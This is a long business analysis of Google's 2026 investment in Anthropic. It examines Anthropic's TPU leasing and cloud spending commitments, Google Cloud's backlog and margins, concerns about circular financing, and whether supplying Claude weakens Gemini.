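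Amazon was already Anthropic's main cloud provider. Axios reported that, in the week of the Google deal, Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on up to five gigawatts of Amazon's computing. The five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom matched that amount. If Google had done nothing, Anthropic might have moved more of its work to Amazon's chips, and bringing it back would have been expensive.

Google Cloud also had a weaker selection of models than Amazon. Thompson mentioned reports that OpenAI's models had become very popular on Amazon's cloud, and asked Kurian whether they would come to Google's. "We would love to have them," Kurian said. In April, Amazon could offer Claude and OpenAI's models, while Google could offer Claude and Gemini. If Claude had become harder to get through Google, some of Google's business customers would have had a good reason to move to Amazon.

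Google might well prefer a market with two strong independent labs to one that OpenAI dominated, even if one of them sometimes beat Gemini. ChatGPT competes with Google's search engine as well as with Gemini, and Search brings in far more money than any AI model does. Claude is best known for writing software, which is less of a threat to Search. Google could also narrow OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in computing capacity.

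Neither Pichai nor Kurian has said any of this, and a company as large as Google would be unwise to say publicly that it funds one competitor to weaken another, because that would attract the attention of competition authorities. Testing this explanation requires knowing what Anthropic would have done without Google. If it could have got the chips elsewhere, Google's money did little to strengthen it against OpenAI. It also matters whether Anthropic can still move its work freely between suppliers or has come to depend on Google.

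### Arming a competitor

The criticism that Google is helping its own competitor starts from the shortage of chips. Pichai said in April that Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if it had been able to meet demand. Critics can therefore argue that every TPU that runs Claude is one that doesn't run Gemini. If Kurian is right that an in-house lab is what makes a great chip, Anthropic also benefits from the work Google DeepMind puts into the TPUs.

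Coding strengthens the criticism, because Claude is best at it and Pichai admitted that Gemini needed to catch up there. Programming tools are also among the most profitable uses of AI so far. A critic could say that Google had supplied money and chips to the company that was beating it in the market it most needed to enter.

Thompson's question to Kurian is the clearest statement of this worry in an interview, though he did not assert it himself. By July the question was common. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reported that analysts wanted to know whether Google had quietly given up the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026), a note from the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, highlighted two subjects on which analysts had pressed Google's managers: Gemini's pace against rival labs, and where the scarce computing goes.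 The note did not claim that one had caused the other.

Google replied that Gemini comes first. Asked in April how he chose between projects, Pichai said he starts with what DeepMind needs to train the best models, then plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. In July he added that, within the cloud business, Google first makes sure it can run its own models for customers. He said it increasingly meets outside demand for raw computing power by installing TPUs in buildings that belong to the customer or a third party.

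Kurian also objected to the premise, calling it "overly simplistic" to think that giving chips to one user means taking them from another. When a customer buys TPUs outright and houses them itself, Google gets the cash without paying for a data centre and can spend it on more capacity. This works over a year or two, but less well in a month when the factories have no more chips to sell.

The disagreement depends on two things that could in principle be measured. The first is whether the chips Anthropic received would otherwise have gone to Gemini and made it better or more widely used. The second is how many of Claude's customers would have chosen Gemini if Claude had been worse, slower or unavailable.

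### Money that goes round

Axios wrote on the day of the announcement that "the AI financing circle keeps circling." In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products.

Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it renting TPUs from Google. Google gets the cash back, less the cost of running the chips, and keeps its Anthropic shares. Google Cloud also reports $10 billion of sales. An investor who looks only at those sales would see strong demand for AI computing, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

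The strongest version of the criticism is that higher sales encourage Google to build more data centres, and Anthropic's access to them makes it look more valuable. Other investors then pay more for Anthropic's shares, and Google records a profit on the shares it holds. Sales, share price and profit each seem to confirm the others, but all three could fall together if customers want less AI than everyone had planned for.

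This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Alphabet and Anthropic both disclose a lot about the money, and the shares and chips are real. A company that thinks its customer will succeed may be right to lend it money. People who see the deal as a way to win a customer and people who call it circular are describing the same payments.

Critics and defenders of the deal disagree about where the rest of Anthropic's money comes from. Axios used Amazon to illustrate the circular flow of money. Amazon had offered to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, which would spend $100 billion on Amazon's computing. Anthropic would have to find at least $75 billion elsewhere. If that money comes from businesses that pay for Claude because they find it useful, Amazon has helped a good customer get started. If it comes mostly from other suppliers and from investors impressed by Anthropic's growth, the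 critics have a point. The same reasoning applies to Google's investment.

### From rivalry to balance sheets

The emphasis of the coverage changed in June and July, when reports appeared about Google's lease guarantees, which are promises to pay a data centre's rent if the tenant does not. Until then, critics of the circular money had mostly asked whether Google's sales were as good as they looked. Now they could also ask how much Google would owe if an AI company could not pay its rent.

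Alphabet's July results turned attention to the value of the shares. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, reported a record profit "on paper", because it came from the higher estimated value of Google's holdings. The stake now looked like a very good investment, though in April it had seemed a strange favour to a competitor. Analysts still spent much of that day's call asking whether Gemini was falling behind.

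Google's account of its cloud growth also shifted slightly. In April its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the largest contributor was AI solutions, the products built on models such as Gemini. In July Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, credited "strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions", naming infrastructure, the rented computing, first. The order of two phrases is weak evidence, but it is consistent with customers like Anthropic becoming more important to the business.

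Anthropic's October prospectus gave commentators contracts and accounts to debate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that it would need more. He also described it as profitable, with $131 billion still in hand of the $141 billion it had raised. People worried about circular money could cite the commitments, while those who thought the worry overdone could cite the cash. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic's growth had slowed in the third quarter, partly because its models had lost ground to OpenAI's, which made it look less certain to beat Gemini.

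Two days after the filing, Alphabet reported an $8.7 billion loss on its equity investments for the same quarter. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, did not say which holdings caused it. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled in a year, and Pichai again named AI infrastructure among the main reasons. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was judging Alphabet as a whole when he told Huamani that the quarter made a real case for the company taking the lead in AI from Microsoft, though he was worried about slower growth in Search. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% that evening.

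## What Google earns by supplying chips and cloud computing

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, about three times the most that Google agreed to invest. They signed the contract in March 2026, the same month as the investment. The timing suggests that Google invested to secure Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic was so short of chips that spring that it might have signed without the investment. Anthropic also gets many of its TPUs through Broadcom, which takes a large part of the money.

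### How TPUs reach Anthropic

Google designs TPUs with Broadcom, which helps turn Google's plans into a chip that a factory can produce. The Taiwanese company TSMC then manufactures the chips. Every TPU Anthropic uses is made this way, but the companies that own the chips, operate them and receive Anthropic's payments vary.

In the simplest arrangement, Anthropic rents chips through Google Cloud. Google buys the chips, installs them in its data centres and keeps them running, so it bears the whole cost and receives the whole payment. Google Cloud presented the October 2025 agreement for up to a million TPUs as this kind of arrangement.

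Anthropic also leases TPU equipment from Broadcom through a subsidiary. Rent over the five-year lease totals about $161.2 billion before interest, according to 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the October prospectus. Some of this capacity came online in 2026, and more will follow from 2027. The commitment may have grown quickly, because the figure in an earlier draft of the prospectus was $125.2 billion, according to a Reuters report on KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

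Broadcom does not have to own the equipment. On the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion transaction in which a new company created for this purpose will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an older company of the same kind, which bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, has about $35 billion of debt.

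Fluidstack is one of the firms that house leased chips. It sets up and runs computing clusters for AI companies, often in data centres that belong to someone else. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would work with Fluidstack on $50 billion of data centres, starting in Texas and New York. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a leasing company, probably the older one above, with roughly $36 billion of debt and TPUs that were reportedly going to sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

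The Broadcom lease and the contracts for outside data centres therefore probably cover largely the same machines. Anthropic pays one company for the chips and another for the building and power, so adding up the gigawatts in both would count some of them twice. But some of the outside buildings may not hold TPUs. Cape Fear Advisors also lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus belonging to TeraWulf, a data-centre company, and that space could hold other chips.

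| How Anthropic gets the TPUs | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | What Google earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents them from Google Cloud | Google | Google | The full rental charge, less the cost of chips, buildings and power |
| Leases them from Broadcom | Broadcom or a leasing company | Anthropic or a firm it hires | An undisclosed share of the price |
| Houses leased chips in outside data centres | Usually the leasing company | Fluidstack or a similar operator | Nothing for the building; the same undisclosed share for the chips |

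Google's income from the leased TPUs is the hardest part of its earnings to identify. Google has begun selling complete TPU systems, including the software and optical networking. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian told investors in October that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth. Some of these sales may have been for Anthropic. But the $63 billion announcement describes the equipment as Broadcom's, which suggests that Broadcom sells it and pays Google for its part in the design. Google would then record much less revenue per chip than it does when it rents one out.

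### The minimum Anthropic must spend

Anthropic's contract with Google Cloud runs from April 2026 to July 2033, and the companies amended it several times up to October, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The October prospectus put the contract's minimum at about $114.5 billion. The first amended filing, one week later, put it at $121.3 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

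Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Zinner. If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if Anthropic used only $100 billion of computing by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion.

Anthropic can end the contract only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports the same rule in the amendment of 10 November. Anthropic would still be bound if demand for Claude fell or another company offered a cheaper chip. Its contract with Microsoft lets it cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Zinner mentions no such right against Google, so if Google were very late, Anthropic would probably have to argue that the delay was a breach.

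The contract lasts seven years and four months, so the minimum averages $16.5 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that this is 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue. That percentage implies yearly revenue of about $400 billion, roughly what Alphabet made in 2025. Revenue has since grown, reaching $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic's yearly minimum would be 3.2% of Alphabet's yearly revenue.

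Google Cloud is a better comparison, because the contract belongs to that part of the business. It had revenue of $30.71 billion in the same quarter, or about $123 billion a year at that rate, and Anthropic's average minimum is 13% of that. Losing Anthropic's cloud business would noticeably reduce Google Cloud's revenue but wouldn't do much damage to Alphabet as a whole.

Assuming even payments is a simplification. Sean points out that the minimum becomes revenue only as Google builds and delivers capacity. Much of the new capacity is due from 2027, so the payments are likely to be smaller at first and larger later. Anthropic may also spend more than the minimum.

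### Who supplies the five gigawatts

On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. Later accounts put the total at five gigawatts but differ on who supplies it. The Decoder attributes all five to Google. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* attributes them to Google and Broadcom together, while InterCapital attributes about 3.5 gigawatts to Broadcom.

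These accounts are consistent if Broadcom supplies 3.5 of the five gigawatts and Google Cloud the other 1.5. No published contract confirms the split, but the size of the Google minimum makes it plausible. The industry estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre is $50 billion, including $35 billion of chips. The chips cost $7 billion a year if they last five years, and everything else costs $1 billion a year if it lasts fifteen. At $8 billion a year per gigawatt, before electricity, staff or profit, Anthropic's $16.5 billion minimum would pay for about two gigawatts. Google had already agreed to provide more than one gigawatt in 2026, so the minimum doesn't leave enough for five more.

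This check is rough because TPUs may cost Google less than the industry estimate and Anthropic could spend far more than its minimum. The Broadcom rent does not make it much more precise. The rent comes to $32 billion per gigawatt if divided over five gigawatts and $46 billion if divided over 3.5, and the estimate for chips falls between those figures. The lease also includes some capacity that was running before 2027.

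If the split is right, Google earns its full cloud charge on less than a third of the five gigawatts announced in April. Anthropic's commitments also suggest that Google's share is the smaller one, since Anthropic owes about a third more under the Broadcom lease than under its minimum with Google. Counting all five gigawatts as Google's would therefore overstate what the company gained from the April deal.

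### TPUs for 2028 to 2031

Anthropic has committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, according to Zinner. The final cost depends on prices, how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, and whether other conditions are met. Anthropic left the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

Over four years, these purchases would average $31 billion to $38 billion a year, about twice the yearly minimum with Google. But Google is one of several suppliers, and the filing does not break down the spending by supplier. Renting all of this capacity from Google Cloud would more than double what Anthropic has promised to spend there, but Google's share could be quite small if Anthropic leased most of the chips and put them in outside data centres.

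The purchases show that Anthropic expects to use TPUs into the 2030s. Knowing this helps Google even without a firm figure, because chip designers start work on a new generation years before they can sell it.

### The report of $200 billion

Before the prospectus, most people relied on a May 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. According to The Decoder's summary, the deal starts in 2027 and is part of the five-gigawatt agreement. The commitment would average $40 billion a year, about two and a half times the average minimum in the prospectus.

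The two figures may describe different things. Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* quotes The Information's headline as referring to "Google's Cloud and Chips", so the $200 billion could include TPUs that Anthropic leases or buys outside Google Cloud. The $200 billion could also be what the companies expected Anthropic to spend, while the prospectus gives only the minimum it must spend. Or the terms may have changed, since the companies kept amending the contract until October.

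Zinner, who had used the $200 billion figure in an earlier article, concluded that the filing neither confirms nor corrects it. Adding part of the 2028 to 2031 purchases to the minimum could bring the total to $200 billion, but this would prove little because those purchases are given only as a range of $125 billion to $150 billion, and Google's share of them is unknown. The dates don't match either.

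$121.3 billion is the better figure for what Anthropic must pay Google, because it comes from a document for which the company and its directors are legally liable.

### Google Cloud's backlog

A cloud company's backlog is contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Google's backlog roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to more than $460 billion, and The Information attributed over 40% of it to Anthropic. That share is based on the $200 billion figure and would be about 25% with the October minimum of $114.5 billion.

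On either figure, Anthropic accounts for much of the increase in the backlog, which rose by about $230 billion in those three months. The October minimum would make up half of the rise, and $200 billion would make up nearly all of it. The contract may have had a lower minimum when the companies signed it in March, which would reduce Anthropic's share somewhat.

The backlog had passed $500 billion by the end of June, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026), a Chinese report on Alphabet's July results. So it grew much more slowly after the quarter in which Anthropic signed, as one would expect if one very large contract, and perhaps a few others, had caused that quarter's jump.

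The Information also credited Anthropic with much of Google Cloud's revenue growth, which was 63% in the first quarter, citing the metered version of Claude that runs on Google Cloud. If so, Google was already earning a good deal from Claude before most of the new capacity existed.

### How profitable the business is

Alphabet does not disclose its profit on Anthropic's contract, so the best available evidence is the profit of Google Cloud as a whole.

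Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 36% of its revenue. A year earlier it made $3.59 billion on revenue of $15.16 billion, a margin of 24%. About 48 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit. This suggests that Google is not selling computing to AI companies at a loss, because it named AI infrastructure as one of the main reasons for the growth, and a lot of unprofitable infrastructure should have lowered the margin.

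Google Cloud's margin on Anthropic could still be thin despite the average. Its software and security services usually have higher margins than rented computing, and very large customers tend to get discounts. Google can also record the profit on a TPU system at once when it sells the system outright, but earns money on a rented chip over several years. Google had yet to deliver most of what Anthropic ordered, so the third-quarter results are a poor guide to what that capacity will cost.

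At Google Cloud's average margin, the $121.3 billion minimum would bring in about $44 billion of operating profit, or $6 billion a year. At a 15% margin, it would bring in $18 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. Either amount would be good business but would not transform Alphabet, which made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter alone.

### What Anthropic gets from TPUs

TPUs can be cheaper than GPUs partly because of how they handle data. A TPU sends numbers through a grid of small multipliers, each of which passes its input to the next. In a grid 256 units wide, the chip fetches a number from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications. Fetching a number takes more time and energy than multiplying it, so this reuse saves a lot of both. But Nvidia has added similar, smaller units to its GPUs, so the two designs are closer than they used to be.

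Google also saves by not paying Nvidia's profit on its own chips. In recent years Nvidia has kept roughly 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of its products. A cloud provider that buys GPUs has to recover that markup from its customers. Google still pays Broadcom a profit, but it can pass some of the savings on to its customers.

It is unknown how much of the TPUs' cost advantage Google passes on to Anthropic. Kurian told investors that the latest TPUs, one for training and one for running models, offer much better performance for the money than earlier ones, but this is a seller's claim and compares them only with Google's own older chips. Anthropic has never published what it pays per unit of work on each kind of chip. It still rents large numbers of Nvidia GPUs, which suggests that either TPUs aren't cheap enough for it to use nothing else or it can't get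 enough of them.

The evidence is better that Anthropic benefits from reserving capacity in advance. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under contracts lasting several years. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. If the short-term computing cost 13% more than it would have under longer contracts, the extra cost was as large as the loss. Anthropic also blamed the loss partly on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

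Any supplier could have offered Anthropic a long contract, but Anthropic's software already ran on Google's TPUs, so the company could start using Google's capacity quickly. TPUs also reduced its dependence on Nvidia when every large AI company wanted Nvidia's chips.

### What Google gets against Nvidia

To compete with Nvidia, Google needs outside customers for its TPUs, but most AI engineers learned to work on GPUs, and most AI software runs best on them. A company considering a switch will want to know whether anyone outside Google has used TPUs for frontier work. Claude is about the best example Google could give. Gemini is less persuasive because the people who train it can easily get help from the chip's designers.

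As a demanding customer, Anthropic also helps Google improve its chips. It runs its models on three kinds of chip, so its engineers can tell Google where TPUs fall short of the other two. They are likely to find missing features that Google's own teams have learned to work around.

By October 2026 Google had more than 100 "significant TPU customers", according to Kurian, who named AI labs, trading firms and banks among the sources of demand. Google had also agreed to offer TPU systems through Oracle and the infrastructure provider Crux AI. Nobody can say how many customers came because of Anthropic. Some would have come anyway, since Google had been promoting TPUs for years and chips of every kind were scarce.

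Nvidia also competes by using its large cash reserves to help customers buy its chips, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom "is having to follow suit" by lending Anthropic money for its lease. Google may be under the same pressure, because a challenger that sells only chips is at a disadvantage when the leading seller also offers financing.

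This makes the investment look more like an ordinary cost of selling AI chips in 2026. But it did not stop Anthropic from buying computing elsewhere. Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based computing, about as much as the minimum it has committed to pay Google.

### Would Anthropic have bought the capacity anyway?

Anthropic would very likely have bought a lot of TPU capacity without the new investment. Five months before Google signed the financing, Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and in March 2026 it was turning away work from paying customers. It has also signed large contracts with suppliers that are not known to have invested in it. For example, it has committed up to $44.6 billion to the cloud company Nscale and about $41.3 billion to another, Lambda, according to 每经网.

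Anthropic did not need Google's money in particular. Other investors had just invested $30 billion in the company, and venture capital firms were reportedly offering more money at a much higher valuation. Anthropic could have used their money to rent the same chips.

One argument that the investment made a difference is that Anthropic's supplier contracts with a firm minimum are with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all own shares in Anthropic. By contrast, either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable. It found no other buyer of AI computing with a contract marked that way, though many of those buyers disclose much less about their terms.

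Investors may therefore have got firmer promises in return for their money. The pattern may also arise because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the largest cloud companies and can insist on a minimum from anyone who wants this much capacity. With so few contracts to compare, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

Anthropic's finances in March also made such a large promise hard to believe. It was agreeing to pay Google an average of more than three times its 2025 revenue every year until 2033. A supplier about to build data centres for such a customer would want some assurance that it could pay. Google's $10 billion helped, and the later financing, which depends partly on Anthropic's computing agreements, may have helped more. The position had changed by October, when Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion in a week without Google promising any further investment.

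Google also gave up less by investing $10 billion in Anthropic than it would have by offering a $10 billion discount on chips, because it received shares in return. It bought them at less than half the price other investors soon paid. The investment therefore did not need to bring Google much extra business to justify its cost.

Without the investment, Anthropic would probably still have become one of Google's largest TPU customers, but it might have signed for fewer years or a lower minimum commitment and given more of its new work to Amazon.

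## Whether supplying Anthropic weakens Gemini

Supplying Anthropic hurts Gemini if the chips would otherwise have gone to Gemini, or if Claude's customers would otherwise have bought Gemini. The evidence on both points is thin, but it suggests the harm is moderate. Claude has probably taken some business customers from Gemini, especially for coding. But when chips ran short, Google Cloud's other customers probably lost more than Gemini did.

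### Where Claude and Gemini compete

Anthropic makes most of its money from businesses, which Google Cloud also wants as Gemini customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. A software company that pays this way can try the same task on Claude and Gemini and keep using whichever gives better results for the price.

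Both companies also sell coding tools and office assistants. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's rush for computing power to demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its office assistant.

Google and Anthropic hardly compete in advertising, which brings in most of Google's revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude has no advertising tier and no sponsored answers. Claude could still hurt Google by drawing searches away from it, but there is little sign of this so far. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the price per click rose 4%. Clicks grew more slowly than the 11% for the first nine months as a whole, but ChatGPT is a more likely cause than Claude because it has many more users.

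Anthropic also has nothing like Google's position on phones. Google makes Android, and Apple uses Gemini for Siri. Google and Anthropic do compete for chatbot subscribers, but subscriptions are the smaller part of Anthropic's business.

In July SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, called Anthropic the "clear clubhouse leader" in selling AI to businesses, a golf term meaning that it was ahead but could still be overtaken. SemiAnalysis was comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, not Google. Google's accounts don't show how Gemini was doing against Anthropic, because Google Cloud's revenue includes both Gemini sales and the rent Anthropic pays for computing. That revenue's growth rose from 82% in the second quarter to 103% in the third, but this doesn't show that Gemini was winning customers.

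Claude's lead looked less secure by the autumn. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz mentioned two possible reasons for the slowdown, the ground Claude had lost to OpenAI's models and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If competition from OpenAI was the main cause, a weaker Claude helps OpenAI at least as much as it helps Gemini.

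Google released Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of October. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) reported that Google built the model for agents that run continuously and focused on improving its coding and scientific work. The headline says it swept the leaderboards. Launch-day scores are weak evidence of what customers will buy, because companies choose which results to publish and few customers have yet tried the model on their own work.

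If Gemini 4 proves better at coding, Google could win customers back quickly. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than it had earned in the previous three months. It is trying to change this by offering discounts to customers who sign for several years and commit to a minimum spend. Any harm to Gemini would last longer if more customers accept.

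### Selling Claude beside Gemini

Google Cloud sells Claude alongside Gemini, so Google distributes a product it competes with. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as both cloud providers and competitors. Zinner found that all three are also customers, buying Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products.

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, an online store where a cloud company's customers can add other firms' software to their existing account. Sales through these marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $7.8 billion), up from 11% in all of 2023 (about $4.5 million). The 48% covers all three cloud companies, and Amazon may well account for the largest part, since it has been Anthropic's main cloud partner.

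Anthropic itself signs the contract with the customer "while paying a fee to each CSP" (cloud service provider), according to the prospectus as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the half-year, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. If that sum includes the fees, they averaged at most about 40% of marketplace sales. The real figure must be well below this, because the sum also covered salespeople and advertising.

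Google's fee on cloud sales affects how much of Anthropic's growth came at Google's expense. Before the prospectus appeared, Futurum Group asked whether Anthropic should count these sales gross or net. When a customer spends $100, Anthropic would record the full $100 as revenue and the fee as a cost under gross accounting, but only what is left after the fee under net accounting. If Anthropic uses the gross method, some of the revenue that seems to show Claude beating Gemini goes to Google.

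Google would gain little by refusing to sell Claude, because the same customer could buy it elsewhere.

### What Google keeps from each sale

A simple example shows how much Google loses when a customer chooses Claude. The assumptions are illustrative, though some come from the companies' accounts.

Suppose a business spends $100 on either Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about $15 per $100, so this example assumes that running either model takes $15 of computing at rental prices. It also assumes that providing this computing costs Google $10, which gives Google a profit margin close to Google Cloud's average, and that Google charges a 20% fee when it sells Claude.

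| What the customer buys | Google's revenue | Google's computing cost | What Google keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini from Google Cloud | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| Claude from Google Cloud, on Google's TPUs | $35 ($20 fee and $15 rent) | $10 | $25 |
| Claude directly from Anthropic, on Google's TPUs | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Claude from Amazon, on Amazon's chips | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When a customer buys Claude on Google Cloud, Google is $65 worse off if the customer would otherwise have chosen Gemini, but $25 better off if the customer would otherwise have bought an OpenAI model from another cloud company.

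On these numbers, 28 sales of Gemini are worth about as much to Google as 100 sales of Claude through Google Cloud. Google comes out ahead if fewer than 28 in 100 of those Claude customers would otherwise have chosen Gemini. If the fee were 10%, the threshold would be 17 in 100. For customers who buy directly from Anthropic, the threshold is only about six in 100, so the critics' case is much stronger for those sales.

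The example leaves out the cost of training Gemini, because Google pays that whichever model this customer picks. It also leaves out the cost of selling Gemini and any discount Google gives to win the customer, so the $90 is too high.

The rent could be higher or lower than $15. Anthropic spends about $55 on computing for every $100 of revenue, mostly to develop new models. If it rented all of this from Google, Google would keep about $38 from a sale of Claude through its cloud, and the threshold would rise to about 43 in 100. Until Anthropic has used up its minimum commitment to Google, however, Google earns a fee from a new Claude customer but no extra rent.

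Google also gains as a shareholder when Claude's success raises Anthropic's value.

### Too few chips

The example assumes that Google has enough chips to serve everyone, but in 2026 it did not. Pichai told the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz in October that Google plans its computing two to three years ahead, and that its current capacity reflects choices he made in 2024. He said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He added that companies across the industry would have preferred to plan for twice as much.

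When the supply of TPUs is fixed, Gemini can't use the ones that Anthropic uses. Google had promised Anthropic well over one gigawatt of capacity for 2026. Google's capital spending budget was about $180 billion, according to Cheeky Pint's *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*. At the industry estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would build about 3.6 gigawatts, so the promised capacity equals more than a quarter of what the budget could build. This comparison is rough because Google also spends on other things and most of a year's spending produces capacity later.

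Only $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Much of the rest went to developing new models, so Google's chips probably help Anthropic build future versions of Claude as well as sell the current one.

A shortage also makes the table's numbers look worse for Google. The same $10 of computing earns it $90 from a Gemini customer but at most $25 from a Claude customer. If Google turned away Gemini customers to supply Anthropic, it made a mistake that cost it at least $65 for every $10 of computing.

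In October, Pichai repeated that DeepMind has first call on Google's chips. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", which implies that Google Cloud's customers, rather than DeepMind, go without. Anthropic may be one of them, since its prospectus says it has sometimes sought more computing than cloud providers were willing to supply.

Pichai has an obvious reason to reassure investors about Gemini, and he did not say how much revenue Google had given up or how many chips DeepMind received. DeepMind's first call on chips is also most valuable while Google is still planning, because Google Cloud plans around existing commitments and Anthropic's contract lasts until 2033. If DeepMind discovers in 2028 that it needs more chips than it expected, Google can't simply take back those it has promised to Anthropic.

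Gemini's progress in 2026 somewhat supports Pichai's account. Supplying Anthropic didn't prevent Google from training and releasing a new flagship model, Gemini 4, during the shortage, though more chips might have let it finish sooner or run more experiments.

A lack of chips is also a poor explanation for Gemini's weakness in coding. Anthropic was ahead in coding even though it almost certainly had far less computing power than Google, and was so short of it in the spring that it put limits on its paying customers. Google may have needed better training data, a better product or an earlier focus on programmers, and Anthropic's TPUs would not have provided any of these.

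### Renting from SpaceX

Google has also had to rent computing from other companies. SpaceX disclosed in early June that Google would pay it about $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to 智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026). That comes to about $30 billion.

Google rents computing to Anthropic, and both companies rent additional computing from SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceX to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, more than three times what Google pays.

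Google's deal with SpaceX looks like evidence that Google promised Anthropic more computing capacity than it could spare. The deal costs about $11 billion a year, two-thirds of Anthropic's average yearly minimum payment to Google. If Google had kept Anthropic's TPUs for itself, it might not have needed SpaceX.

But the SpaceX deal does not show that Gemini was short of computing capacity. Pichai had defended renting capacity as a way to keep large cloud customers, and this deal may have the same purpose, though it lasts longer than the arrangements he described. Anthropic's capacity from SpaceX uses Nvidia chips. If Google's does too, it would be more useful to cloud customers who want GPUs than to Gemini, which Google develops mainly on TPUs.

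If Google resells the capacity to customers, its net cost is much less than $11 billion a year. At the price it paid, Google would lose no money, though it would miss the profit it usually makes on its own data centres. The contract's end date is consistent with a stopgap, because by mid-2029 Google should have the capacity it decided to build in 2026.

### Chips that might not otherwise exist

Google's best defence is that Anthropic's orders increase the number of TPUs. A company with a customer committed until 2033 can safely order more chips and buildings than one without that commitment. On this view, Anthropic is using capacity that Google would not have built for Gemini.

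How well this defence works depends on the year. Anthropic signed its contract in March 2026, too late to affect how many chips Google had that year. Much of the new capacity arrives from 2027, but if Google plans two to three years ahead, it had already settled a good part of its 2027 supply. So some of what Anthropic gets that year probably comes out of capacity Google would have had anyway. The defence is much stronger from 2028, because Google has had time to order more.

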